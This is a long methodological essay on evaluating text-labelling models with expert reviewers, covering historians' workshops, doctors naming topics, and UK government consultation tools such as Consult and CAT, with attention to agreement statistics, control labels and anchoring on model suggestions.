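or about ten percentage points either way. They were not independent, because only three people made them, and a strict or lenient person is strict or lenient throughout. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how much more alike one person's answers are than answers from different people. With 26 answers each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 78 judgements are worth about 22 independent ones, and the margin grows to 19 points. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the first workshop that historians preferred the model's labels to the reference labels, or from the second that they preferred the reverse.

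A more serious problem is that nobody knows how often the participants would have accepted a wrong label. Let p be the share of the model's labels that are correct, a the share of correct labels that participants call useful, and b the share of wrong labels that they call useful. Then

share judged useful = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In the second workshop, participants judged 79% of the model's labels useful. If the reference labels are correct, participants accepted about 84% of correct labels (a = 0.84). If they accepted only 20% of wrong labels, then 92% of the model's labels were correct (p = 0.92) and the model is excellent. If they accepted 75% of wrong labels, only 44% were correct (p = 0.44), which is not far above the strict test's figure. The workshop result fits both cases. To distinguish them, the organizers would have needed to include some labels they knew were wrong on the worksheet.

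### Events that never reached the sheet

The participants judged only words that the model had labelled, so their judgments do not measure recall, as Verkijk and Vossen acknowledge. Recall in the strict test was 0.13, which means the model labelled only about 34 of the 260 words with a reference label on these pages exactly as the reference did.

The simplified model missed all 19 words on these pages that the reference labels marked as referring to violence, repression or conflict, even when any label from that group counted as correct. It lacked the component that specialized in violence, although its other components had learned the same labels. The full model did only slightly better, finding 8% of the 73 violence words in the whole test set.

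Participants could have marked every label on the sheet as useful without noticing this. Verkijk and Vossen warn that a system that finds only the common events would misrepresent the company's history. Its employees wrote about trade far more often than about enslaving people or besieging towns, so violent events are rare in the training data too. A historian of slavery would therefore find almost nothing when searching, though the model might be good enough for a historian of shipping.

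### Four tasks for an expert

Organizers can find such gaps by also asking experts to assign their own labels, name a category from typical examples, or search unlabelled texts for what the model missed.

Having experts assign labels takes longest, but it reveals both false alarms and misses, provided they read whole texts. Cherix, Fleury and Mugellini (2026) had historians test a language model on a 16th-century source. *Interrogating the Machine* reports that the events, people and places the model extracted closely matched those the historians had identified by hand. The system also lets historians correct the model's proposals and ask it for explanations, which may help with research, but only the comparison with work done by hand can reveal what the model overlooked.

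Asking experts to name a category tests whether the pattern a model has learned makes sense to the people who would use it. In *Patient Triage by Topic Modeling of Referral Letters* (Spasic and Button, 2020), software with no preset list of labels analysed 576 letters referring patients with hip or knee pain and formed 11 "topics", each a set of words that tended to occur in the same letters. Two doctors specializing in rehabilitation medicine then looked at the 30 most relevant words for each topic. Working separately, they wrote a short description of the group of patients that the words suggested and rated their confidence in it. They then saw each other's descriptions and rated how similar these were, on a scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar".

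Both doctors rated the descriptions as similar for nine of the 11 topics. For one of the remaining two topics, one doctor wrote "Patients with amputation of the lower extremities" and the other wrote "Poor mobility due to asymmetries". A developer who had seen only the word list might have used either as the topic's name without suspecting a problem.

Spasic and Button report a kappa of 0.73, which measures how far the two doctors agreed when rating the similarity of their descriptions, not how far the descriptions themselves agreed. If the doctors had described every topic differently and both said so, their ratings would still have matched. The two failed topics raise kappa because both doctors rated those descriptions as dissimilar. Without these topics, kappa recalculated from the published ratings falls to 0.22, even though the doctors rated almost all of the other nine descriptions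 as moderately or very similar. The count of similar descriptions, nine out of 11, is more informative than either kappa.

Even that count may be too high, because the doctors were judging their own work. For one topic, one doctor described a knee condition more common in women, and the other described a cyst behind the knee linked to jobs that involve standing. One of them rated the two descriptions moderately similar and the other rated them very similar. A third doctor could have judged the descriptions more impartially. A stricter test would ask other doctors to sort new letters using only the topic names. If they could not, the names would be of little use in a clinic, even if they sounded sensible.

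Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) reviewed software for sorting referrals in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language* and found ten studies that compared it with human sorting. Only three assessed whether it was feasible in a clinic, and the naming task was one of them. They cite the kappa of 0.73 as confirmation that clinicians could interpret the topics well. But the two doctors never saw the letters behind a topic, so their descriptions cannot show whether the software put any particular patient in the right group.

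Experts can also look for cases the classifier missed, but this requires a lot of reading when a label is rare. Suppose a classifier has correctly flagged 200 case notes and left 10,000 unflagged. Experts read 60 randomly chosen unflagged notes and find no misses. At the 95% confidence level, almost 5% of the unflagged notes could still be misses. That is nearly 500 notes, so recall could be as low as 200 / 700, or 29%.

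| Task | What the expert sees | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a shown label | A text with the model's label | Precision, by the expert's own standard | Anything the model left unlabelled |
| Assigning a label | A text and the label definitions | Precision, recall and agreement between experts | Whether a wrong label would still be useful |
| Naming a category | Typical words or texts without a name | Whether the category makes sense to its users | Whether individual texts are in the right category |
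| Looking for misses | Texts the model left unlabelled | How often the model misses something | False alarms |

### Recruiting and briefing participants

*Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 23 people working in and around journalism, and organizers can borrow its format for the day. The participants discussed how to test AI systems on newsroom tasks such as summarizing and fact-checking, but they did not judge a classifier's labels. The format is well documented, but the workshop provides no evidence that it makes people's judgements more accurate.

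Li and colleagues invited people who had used AI tools for news, and chose them to represent different roles and kinds of organization. Seventeen had worked in journalism for more than five years, but the group also included an engineer, an AI strategist and a director of technology with less than a year. That mixture suits a discussion about what to test, but to judge labels, participants need to know the distinctions the labels are meant to capture, whatever they know about AI. In several sessions, the journalists asked who counts as an expert, and mentioned editorial staff, the legal team and the audience as possibilities.

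A short entrance task is better than a question about years of experience. The historians' translation test is a good model, but organizers should add a few texts that require knowledge of the subject. For example, a social worker might have to distinguish a parent's current drug use from a grandparent's. If organizers also want to know how newcomers would use the labels, they can invite some and report their results separately.

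Before their workshop, Li and colleagues asked participants in a survey to rate the importance of various tasks and values from 1 to 7, and used the answers to choose topics and form groups. The workshop opened with definitions and an overview of existing tests to give everyone some common knowledge. For a worksheet session, the briefing should include the label definitions, a few worked examples and a practice round. Organizers should also explain what the labels will be used for. Li and colleagues' participants thought that a newsroom's internal tools could be less accurate than tools whose output goes to the public, and historians may likewise accept errors in a search tool that they would not accept in a table of statistics. It is best not to mention the model's test score, which could make participants more trusting or more suspicious.

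### Choosing what goes on the sheet

Organizers should stratify the sample by label, as in a blind comparison, or the worksheet will consist mostly of common labels, as the historians' did. *Informed Evaluation of Text Analysis Tools* (2024) presents a tool for choosing documents by hand, by search terms and metadata, or by how difficult the documents are and how much models disagree about them.

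Search terms alone are not enough to find cases the model missed. The VOC project's annotators had spent years compiling a list of words that refer to events, but searching with that list alone found only 3% of the violence words in the test set. Dates and places can help. For example, a historian who knows when the company was at war can check letters from those years for violence on pages where the model found none.

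As controls, the sheet should also include reference labels that several experts have agreed on and labels that are deliberately wrong, to show how readily participants accept each kind. The wrong labels have to be plausible. Anyone would notice "Killing" on a word for loading silk, but "Buying" on a word for selling would test whether participants had read the sentence. Participants should know that some labels are wrong, but not which ones.

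The order of the items also matters. In the first historians' workshop, three of the six participants never reached the reference labels, so the organizers could not use them to check those participants' standards. Organizers can avoid this by scattering the reference labels through the sheet and giving each participant a different random order, which also keeps tiredness from affecting the same items for everyone. Texts without labels should come first, because seeing a label can influence what an expert looks for later.

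The following plan would fit into 90 minutes, the length of a group session in the journalism workshop:

| Activity | Items | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and practice round | 5 practice items | 15 minutes |
| Marking everything relevant in unlabelled texts | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Judging the model's labels | 30 | 20 minutes |
| Judging control labels, mixed in with the model's | 10 correct, 10 wrong | 13 minutes |
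| Discussion | The most disputed items | 20 minutes |

This allows 40 seconds for each label and two minutes for each unlabelled text, which may suit short case notes but could be too little for 17th-century letters with sentences half a page long. A trial with two or three people will show how long the items take. The historians judged an average of 55 of the model's labels each in the first workshop and 64 in the second. University of Antwerp (2026) scheduled an hour and 45 minutes for a similar session by the VOC project on evaluating automatic labels.

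### Asking the question

Choosing between "useful" and "misleading" is quick, but it combines two questions that organizers can ask separately. The first is whether the label is correct, with the options "yes", "wrong label", "no label needed" and "can't tell". The second is whether the label would help or mislead someone doing a specified task, such as finding every letter about a siege. With both answers, organizers can identify wrong labels that still lead to the right passage and correct labels that nobody needs.

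A worksheet should include a "can't tell" option, because a forced choice makes an unsure expert's answer look certain. After their workshop, Li and colleagues built three sample tests from data that reporters had used for published stories. One of them tested how models responded to entries the reporters had marked as "unsure". If experts filling in a worksheet are unsure about the same texts, those texts may lack the information that any model would need to label them reliably.

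Each item also needs a comment field and enough of the surrounding text for participants to judge the label. Comments take time, so organizers might request one only when a participant rejects a label or can't tell, and ask which label the participant would have chosen instead. A comment such as "this ship was captured, not delivered" shows what the model overlooked, which a verdict of "misleading" alone does not, and may also show that the list of labels has no suitable category.

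### Discussing and analysing the results

Li and colleagues divided their participants into groups of three or four, each with a trained rapporteur who led the conversation and took notes. For every question, participants had a few minutes to think and write before anyone spoke. They put their answers on sticky notes and arranged them on a whiteboard. Written answers preserve opinions that a shy participant might not voice after a senior colleague has spoken. For the same reason, organizers who use a worksheet should collect the sheets, or lock the answers, before discussion begins. Participants may change their minds about a label's meaning during the discussion, and any new verdicts should go in a separate column.

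The journalism workshop was not audio-recorded, so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules. That freedom could matter just as much to clinicians or caseworkers discussing real cases. Without a recording, however, nobody can check the rapporteurs' notes, which Li and colleagues describe as subjective interpretations. They partly compensated by having all six rapporteurs compare themes straight after the workshop and asking them to comment on the later analysis. A worksheet study depends less on such notes because participants write down their own verdicts.

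The analysis should begin with the control items. If participants accepted most of the deliberately wrong labels, their approval of the model's labels is weak evidence that those labels are correct. If they rejected many of the agreed reference labels, the organizers should read the comments to find out whether participants misunderstood the definitions or had good reasons to object. The organizers can then use both acceptance rates to solve the equation for p and estimate how many of the model's labels are correct, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the control items match the model's real errors. They should do this separately for each group of labels with enough judgements.

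They should also show each participant's results, since an average can hide one person who accepted everything. For the same reason, recruiting more people is better than giving a few people longer sheets. Three participants judging 100 labels each and ten judging 30 each both produce 300 judgements. With the same ρ of 0.1 as before, the three participants' judgements are equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and the ten participants' judgements to about 77.

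## Officials reviewing labels in live government consultations

British officials have used a tool called Consult to review a model's labels on tens of thousands of answers to real public consultations. In a workshop, by contrast, experts judge a few dozen labels each, and their judgments have no practical consequences. The officials changed the labels they disagreed with, and the software recorded every change and the time spent on each answer. These records can show which labels officials tend to change and how, but they don't show how officials would have labelled the answers without seeing the model's labels first.

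### How Consult works

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors normally read a sample, draw up a list of common themes, and then read everything and note which themes each answer mentions. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to do most of this. (The Department for Transport has a similar tool.)

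DSIT's *Consult*, an official record published in May 2025, describes a series of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model first sorts the answers to a question by whether they agree with the proposal. It then lists the themes in each batch of answers, merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce themes such as "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials who work on the policy edit and approve the list. Finally, the model assigns each answer any number of the approved themes.

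The labels are themes, and each consultation question has its own set. A good score on one consultation is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a new topic has no reference labels until officials create them by reviewing the model's work. The screen shows one answer beside a list of themes, with the model's choices already ticked. The reviewer ticks or unticks boxes and saves the result.

### The Scottish test

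Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses to six open questions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six officials divided the answers between them, so each answer had one reviewer. They left the model's themes unchanged in 60% of answers. The mean F1 per answer was 0.76.

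The reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so the model assigned fewer themes than they thought the answers contained. For the question with the shortest theme list, Makinson and colleagues published the changes to each theme. From these it is possible to work out precision and recall theme by theme, with the officials' final choices as the reference:

| Theme | Assigned by Consult | Removed | Added | Final count | Precision | Recall |
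|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| F | 53 | 11 | 29 | 71 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| G | 41 | 5 | 21 | 57 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| J | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| All ten themes | 960 | 148 | 216 | 1,028 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The model applied theme A more often than the officials did and theme B less often. Theme A accounted for more than half of all removals on this question, and theme B for almost a third of the additions. Makinson and colleagues found similar concentrations on the other questions. A better description of one or two themes might therefore prevent many of the errors. A model with the same number of errors spread randomly across themes could have the same F1 but be much harder to fix.

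A single official who disliked theme A could also have produced many of the 84 removals, because each answer had only one reviewer. The evaluators could check this by counting each reviewer's changes separately. They could also count how often a reviewer replaced A with B in the same answer, since frequent replacements would suggest that the two themes overlap.

The recall figures are probably too high, because a reviewer can overlook a missing theme more easily than a wrong one that is already ticked. Even so, the model missed half the answers that the officials assigned to the rarest theme, J, though that is only five answers.

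### Themes missing from the list

When no listed theme fitted an answer, the model and the reviewers had two further options. "Other" was for a relevant reason that the list did not cover, and "No Reason Given" was for an answer with no clear reason. The model used "Other" less often than the reviewers did (47 times compared with 793) and "No Reason Given" more often (1,086 times compared with 723).

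In 32% of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". When someone gave a reason that was not on the list, the model often recorded them as having given none. An official who relied on the unchecked results would conclude that these people had nothing specific to say. This is a worse mistake than choosing a neighbouring theme, and the F1 of 0.76 does not reveal it.

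In interviews, reviewers said they had sometimes used "Other" even when no theme was missing, either because an answer had a negative tone or because they had overlooked an existing theme. The log does not distinguish these cases, so the 793 uses of "Other" are not a count of views missing from the themes. A comment field would have let reviewers record their reason each time.

The interviews also suggest that the model had found many of the missing themes, but that they were lost before the final list. Before the model assigned any themes, four officials reviewed its short list and the longer list from which it had condensed that list. They suggested merging, splitting or rewording themes, an engineer made the changes, and they repeated this several times. When the officials later went back to the answers marked "Other", they often felt that the long list had covered those answers.

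The officials concluded that they should have trusted the model's original themes more and changed them less. They may be too hard on themselves. For example, they split a theme for "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic because they knew what decisions the analysis had to inform, which was information the model lacked.

A bigger difficulty was that officials had to approve the themes before seeing how the model would apply them. They started with three example answers per theme, asked for more, and later got ten. They also feared that they could not change a theme after approving it, and so had to get every theme perfect. Makinson and colleagues propose assigning themes to a sample of answers before approval, so that officials can spot a theme the model keeps misapplying. This seems right, and it would also reveal a missing theme while there was still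 time to add it.

### Do the rankings matter more than the counts?

The government's main defence of Consult's errors is that they hardly affect how themes rank by frequency. Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about which themes are most common than about exact numbers. It would matter if the top theme fell to third place, but much less if it stayed first with 220 mentions instead of 300. They therefore ranked the themes twice, by the model's counts and by the reviewers', and measured how many places each theme moved.

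Themes moved by an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question, but on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. Makinson and colleagues illustrate the method with the question in the table above, where no theme moved more than one place, and describe the top three as unchanged. The same three themes are at the top, but the first two swapped places. The model put A ahead of B by 41 answers, while the reviewers put B ahead by 79, so an official who reported A as the public's most common point would have been wrong.

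Officials publish counts as well as rankings. Independent Water Commission (2025), the summary of a consultation on reforming the water industry in England and Wales, lists the top five themes for a question with the share of answers that mention each. For one question, these include climate resilience at 11%, holistic water management at 10% and regulation and accountability at 9%. The model's count for theme A in the Scottish test was 27% higher than the reviewers' count. An error of that size could easily change the order of three themes so close together, and the published percentages would be wrong even if the order stayed the same.

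Rankings are also a poor way to check what happens to rare views. When the Incubator later evaluated Consult for the Department for Work and Pensions, it compared rankings only for themes that appeared in at least 5% of the answers to a question, because a few changes can move a rarer theme several places. Each question had about 4,200 reviewed answers on average, so a theme that 200 people raised would be excluded. With this cut-off, themes moved by half a place on average, and none moved more than three places. The Scottish evaluation had no cut-off, so the improvement over its results may partly reflect the change in method.

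Whether this matters depends on why the government is consulting. A consultation is not a vote, and the most common themes may mainly reflect who organized the most responses. Of the 50,114 responses to the water consultation, 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns. A theme count gives every response equal weight, even though one engineer who points out that a proposal would not work may be more useful than a thousand people who repeat a slogan.

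The Independent Water Commission partly dealt with this by having policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. This safeguard did not cover members of the public who made unusual points on the online form. Officials reviewed all 800 responses to a smaller consultation on digital inclusion by hand as well as with AI tools, according to *Digital Inclusion Action Plan*. *Insights*, the Incubator's list of its own publications, reports that the officials trusted the tool's theme assignments but still had to read all the responses to write the full report.

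The ranking argument is reasonable if officials want to know what most people raised, provided they treat close rankings as ties. It does not help them find out whether anyone raised something they had not thought of, so they need to look at what reviewers put under "Other" for that.

### The Work and Pensions test

A much larger evaluation followed in August 2025. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions from a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked the model's themes for the same 1,000 answers to each question. In the second phase, one reviewer checked up to 5,000 answers per question.

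| Comparison | Answers | Identical themes | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with another, first phase | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer, second phase | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

As in Scotland, the reviewers mostly added themes, with 19,047 additions and 6,498 removals. In the second phase, they chose "None of the above", which was not available to the model, for 4.5% of answers. The Incubator takes this as a sign that the list covered the common themes. The figure is better than the 14% of Scottish answers to which reviewers added "Other", but it still represents about 3,200 answers. The evaluation does not report whether these answers made hundreds of different points or shared a few that were missing from the list.

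The evaluators also checked whether the tool worked equally well for disabled people and others, which matters in a consultation on disability benefits. The mean F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a health condition or disability and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of answers in both groups. These results are good evidence against a broad bias, but a single yes-or-no question about disability cannot show whether the theme list neglected people with a particular condition.

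Because the Incubator drew up the themes before the consultation closed, it also tested 200 answers per question afterwards. The mean F1 was 0.849, so the themes still suited the later answers.

The median review took 19 seconds, compared with 23 in Scotland. Reviewers spent longer on longer answers and on those they changed more, which the Incubator cites as evidence that they took the time they needed. The Scottish figures support this well. Answers reviewed in under five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 changes, while those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and 1.10 changes.

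The pattern is weaker for Work and Pensions, where the averages rose only from 14 to 70 words and from 0.40 to 0.72 changes per answer. Four changes for every ten answers seems a lot for reviewers who spent less than five seconds on each. Some of these changes may have been easy, but review times alone don't show whether a quick reviewer was careful. Adding some deliberately wrong themes to the screen, like the control labels on a worksheet, would have tested this directly.

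### Is Consult as good as a person?

The Incubator concludes that the model's theme assignments are at least as good as those from a human process, because the model agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. Human agreement is a questionable standard for the reasons given earlier, and this comparison has other problems.

Both reviewers started from the model's themes. Suppose that two careless reviewers each change the themes of 20% of answers, chosen at random, and never make the same change. Each reviewer then matches the model on 80% of answers, but they match each other only when both leave the themes alone:

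0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The model appears to beat the human baseline by 16 points, whatever the quality of its themes, but this comparison depends heavily on whether the reviewers made the same changes. If both had found the same errors and corrected them in the same way, they would have agreed with each other on every answer, and the model would have scored below the human baseline. Seeing the model's themes may also have made the reviewers less willing to change anything.

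The evaluation for the water consultation used the same kind of review with two groups of reviewers. The model's F1 was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, compared with 0.74 between the groups. The press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reported that Consult agreed with at least one group on almost 83% of answers, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55%.

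This is unfair to the reviewers, because the model had two chances to match and each group had only one. Imagine a third group of people who match each of the first two on 55% of answers. The share on which they match at least one group is

0.55 + 0.55 − t

where t is the share on which all three groups agree. If every pair agrees on 55%, t must lie between 0.325 and 0.55, so the third group would match at least one of the others on 55% to 77.5% of answers. Consult's 83% is still higher, but its lead could be as small as 5.5 points instead of 28.

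The published figures can be put to better use. *Insights* reports that reviewers made no changes to 64% to 69% of answers. If these are the figures for the two groups, then both left the model's themes alone in 64 + 69 − 83 = 50% of answers. The other shares follow:

| What the two groups did with Consult's themes | Approximate share of answers |
|---|---|
| Both left them unchanged | 50% |
| One changed them and the other did not | 33% |
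| Both made the same change | 5% |
| Both changed them, but differently | 12% |

The model was probably wrong on the 5% where both groups made the same change, and its answers are also suspect on the 12% where they made different changes. The 33% where only one group made a change are the hardest to interpret, because some may be mistakes the other group missed and others may be arguable. A third expert could re-read a sample to tell these apart, as Grossman and Cormack did with legal documents.

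Another problem with the Work and Pensions evaluation is that the two scores come from different phases. Between the phases, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes for each question. If this made the themes clearer, it would also have helped the reviewers agree with each other, but the evaluators did not measure their agreement again.

The model's agreement with reviewers differed greatly between phases on responses from a campaign, which the evaluators tested separately on three questions in the same two phases. In the first phase, the model's F1 was about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, it was about 0.86 against a single reviewer.

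The Incubator for AI calls these results encouraging and suggests that the model may surpass human agreement, but in the only comparison within a single phase, the model scored slightly lower, with overlapping margins of error. The rise from 0.42–0.46 to 0.86 is also far too large to treat the phases as interchangeable. Revised themes could plausibly explain it, in which case editing the list of themes affected the score more than any difference between model and human. The low first scores do show that reviewers were willing to overrule the model on a large scale.

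The F1 calculation also left out answers with no themes, because the score is undefined when there is nothing to match. The Incubator rightly points out that counting these as perfect agreement would have inflated the model's score. But an answer may also have no theme because its only point is missing from the list, so leaving these answers out can hide cases where the list failed.

The human baseline has also varied widely. Makinson and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 with each other. The model scored lower than that in Scotland (0.76) and about the same for Work and Pensions (0.816). Those earlier reviewers chose identical themes for 62% of answers, slightly less often than the Work and Pensions reviewers did, yet their F1 was 0.10 higher. This may be because they assigned more themes per answer, so more of their disagreements were partial.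 Even scores for agreement between people are therefore not directly comparable across consultations.

The 0.81 probably comes from a test in November 2024 that DSIT describes, since both sources report that two people agreed exactly 62% of the time. Two policy advisers labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser provided the reference labels. The model matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The advisers skipped some answers and put some labels in the wrong place, which suggests they were labelling from scratch. If so, people did better than Consult in the one test where they worked without its suggestions. However, the test covered only three questions, and it used an early version of the tool, so a later version might well have matched the advisers.

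The Incubator's own guidance, *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), offers a better approach. It notes that if human labels count as 100% correct, no tool can be better than a person. It suggests having a senior person check the output, as in the 2024 test, or borrowing the non-inferiority trial from medicine, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment can be than the existing one and still be acceptable. For Consult, officials could set separate margins for missed themes and rare ones. They would then need people to relabel the same answers blind, using the same theme list.

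### How many answers to check

The Scottish officials did not want to review every answer in future, but they were uneasy about trusting the tool without any checks. Members of the public had similar views. For Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 144 people discussed Consult in small groups. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight. Participants thought the share of answers to check should depend on the topic, and many doubted that the model would understand slang, sarcasm or emotional language. Nobody has published Consult's scores for such answers, although evaluators could sample them separately.

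In the water consultation, the experts spent 22 hours checking answers. At about 20 seconds each, they could check roughly 4,000, a small part of what 50,000 respondents wrote. The records of reviewers' changes could help officials use such limited time well. In the Scottish example, checking the 318 answers that the model had assigned to theme A would have caught 84 of the 148 wrong assignments on that question. Finding the missed mentions of theme B would take much more reading. Officials should also check a random sample of the answers marked "No Reason Given", where the Scottish model put many reasons its list did not cover.

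The evidence on Consult has not grown much since 2025. *Insights*, as saved by the National Archives in July 2026, listed four evaluations of the tool, all from 2025 and by the Incubator. A page on the tool, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, still gives the Scottish results as its evidence and says the team is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations. The government plans to make it available to all departments in 2027, and *Consult* (2026) invites officials to join a waiting list because demand exceeds capacity.

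By then, the tool may well use a newer model than GPT-4o, since the Incubator designed it to let the team switch models. A stronger model could miss fewer themes, but officials will still have to decide which themes belong on the list.

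## Whether seeing the model's label changes the expert's answer

Officials who use Consult start with the model's themes already ticked. Those who leave a theme ticked may agree with it or may just see no reason to object. People labeling text are prone to anchoring, or favoring an answer they have already been shown, because many texts have more than one defensible label. A social worker might label a case note "debt" when working alone but accept "housing trouble" if it is already on the screen, and the record would then show agreement with the model.

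Research on medicine and aviation uses a related term, automation bias, for trusting automated advice too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Someone reviewing labels would make the first error by keeping a wrong label and the second by not adding a missing one.

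### A government tool tested both ways

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. CAT is much like Consult. Google's Gemini models generate a draft list of themes, officials edit it, and several models then vote on whether each response mentions each theme.

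In the blind test, people and the tool labelled the same responses separately. In the live test, social researchers saw the themes the tool had assigned to a random sample of responses and changed any themes they disagreed with.

| | Blind test | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Who wrote the themes | People | The tool, with edits by officials |
| Who labelled the responses | Crowdworkers (8 questions), department researchers (3 questions) | Social researchers |
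| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Most of the difference is in precision. In the blind test, almost three in ten of the tool's themes were ones people had not assigned. When researchers could see the themes, they rejected only about one in 25. Anchoring would produce this pattern, since a reader may not think to add a loosely related theme but may find it hard to reject one that is already there.

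The choice between the two results affects the numbers that officials would report. The number of times a tool assigns a theme, divided by the true number, equals recall divided by precision. On the blind figures this is 0.90 / 0.71 = 1.27, so a theme that 10% of people raised would come out at nearly 13%, compared with just under 10% on the other figures. These estimates are rough because the department averaged precision and recall over responses, not themes. The tool gives a confidence interval for each theme, but it calculates the interval by resampling responses that already have labels, so the interval doesn't account for wrong labels.

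### What else differed between the tests

The two tests used different responses, themes and labellers, so the gap of 0.18 in F1 does not measure anchoring. For eight of the 11 blind questions, crowdworkers wrote and labelled the responses, and a theme counted if at least two of three labellers chose it. If two of them overlooked a theme that the tool had correctly found, it counted as a false positive and lowered the tool's precision. On the other three questions, which the department's own researchers labelled, the average F1 was 0.82. Using only these questions reduces the gap by more than a third, but their scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so three questions are too few for a firm estimate.

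The source of the themes may matter too. People wrote the themes for the blind test, whereas the tool proposed those for the live test and officials edited them. A model may well apply themes more accurately when they are in its own wording. The department also upgraded its models during the pilots, but this probably explains little of the gap. The first pilot, a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, already had an F1 of 0.94, about the same as the later pilots.

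One difference may instead have inflated the blind score. The developers had used the blind datasets repeatedly while improving the tool, and the Department for Transport acknowledges that this could have indirectly fitted the tool to those datasets.

Comparing the tool's agreement with human labels to the agreement between people also suggests that seeing the tool's labels may change a researcher's answer. On one question about transport strategy, two researchers who labelled 50 responses independently had a kappa of 0.77 with each other, while the tool's kappa with the human labels was 0.60. On the Kharkiv survey, two people had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, while the tool's kappa was 0.92. The tool exceeded the agreement between people by a wide margin only where a researcher had started from its labels. This evidence covers only two questions with 50 responses each, and the evaluation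 does not specify whether the people compared in Kharkiv had seen the tool's labels.

People may also anchor on one another. The two transport researchers labelled that first question independently. To save time on the next two, they each labelled one question and then checked a tenth of the other's work. Agreement on these was 0.99, but it is unclear from the evaluation whether this is a kappa, which would be far above the earlier 0.77, or raw agreement, which would be up only from 0.97.

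The same contrast appears when the tool proposes themes, before it labels anything. For three questions in the transport strategy consultation, researchers wrote their own themes without seeing the tool's, and only about 60% of the tool's themes matched one of theirs. When officials reviewed the tool's themes for 19 questions from the consultation, they kept 89%, even though they had to read a sample of responses and justify each theme in a comment. In the blind comparison, a language model judged which themes matched, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The officials may also have been right to keep themes that the researchers had missed.

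### Why reviewers changed labels

The researchers in the live test read the responses and objected to some of the tool's labels. They said it sometimes "read too much between the lines" by assigning a related theme without direct evidence in the response. They said that in other cases it had got "the wrong end of the stick", for instance by misjudging whether a response was favourable. One user wanted to know the tool's typical mistakes in advance so they could watch for them.

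These comments explain only the labels that reviewers changed. If reviewers also had to point to the words that support a few of the labels they kept, evaluators could tell whether the reviewers agreed with those labels or just didn't object. This would be especially useful for themes that are implied but not stated, since a hurried reviewer is most likely to let those through.

The Department for Transport now makes the review of individual labels optional, partly because of the strong results and partly because it considers getting the list of themes right more important than exact counts. The second reason is better. The 0.93 result is weak support for skipping the review, because the reviewers who produced it had seen the tool's labels.

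### Hiding and showing labels on the same texts

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) avoided most of these problems by keeping the texts and labels the same and varying the model suggestions people saw. Its 410 participants were crowdworkers, not domain experts. In the main experiment, they used a list of 20 labels to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw no suggestions, while other groups saw labels from GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted in the form.

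The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when they were shown. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but their F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

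GPT-4's suggestions changed workers' labels enough to alter a finding. Unaided workers labelled four excerpts as "basing decisions on data", which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Workers who saw the suggestions gave 19 excerpts that label, which made it tied for second most common.

Schroeder and colleagues describe this as inflation of the model's score, which is accurate when the labels are used to evaluate the model. It is harder to say whether the labels became worse. Unaided crowdworkers had only low to medium agreement with each other on this task, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have corrected careless work. The experiment included no labels that were known to be wrong, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed the crowdworkers' labeling. They call for a follow-up with domain experts, who might reject suggestions more confidently.

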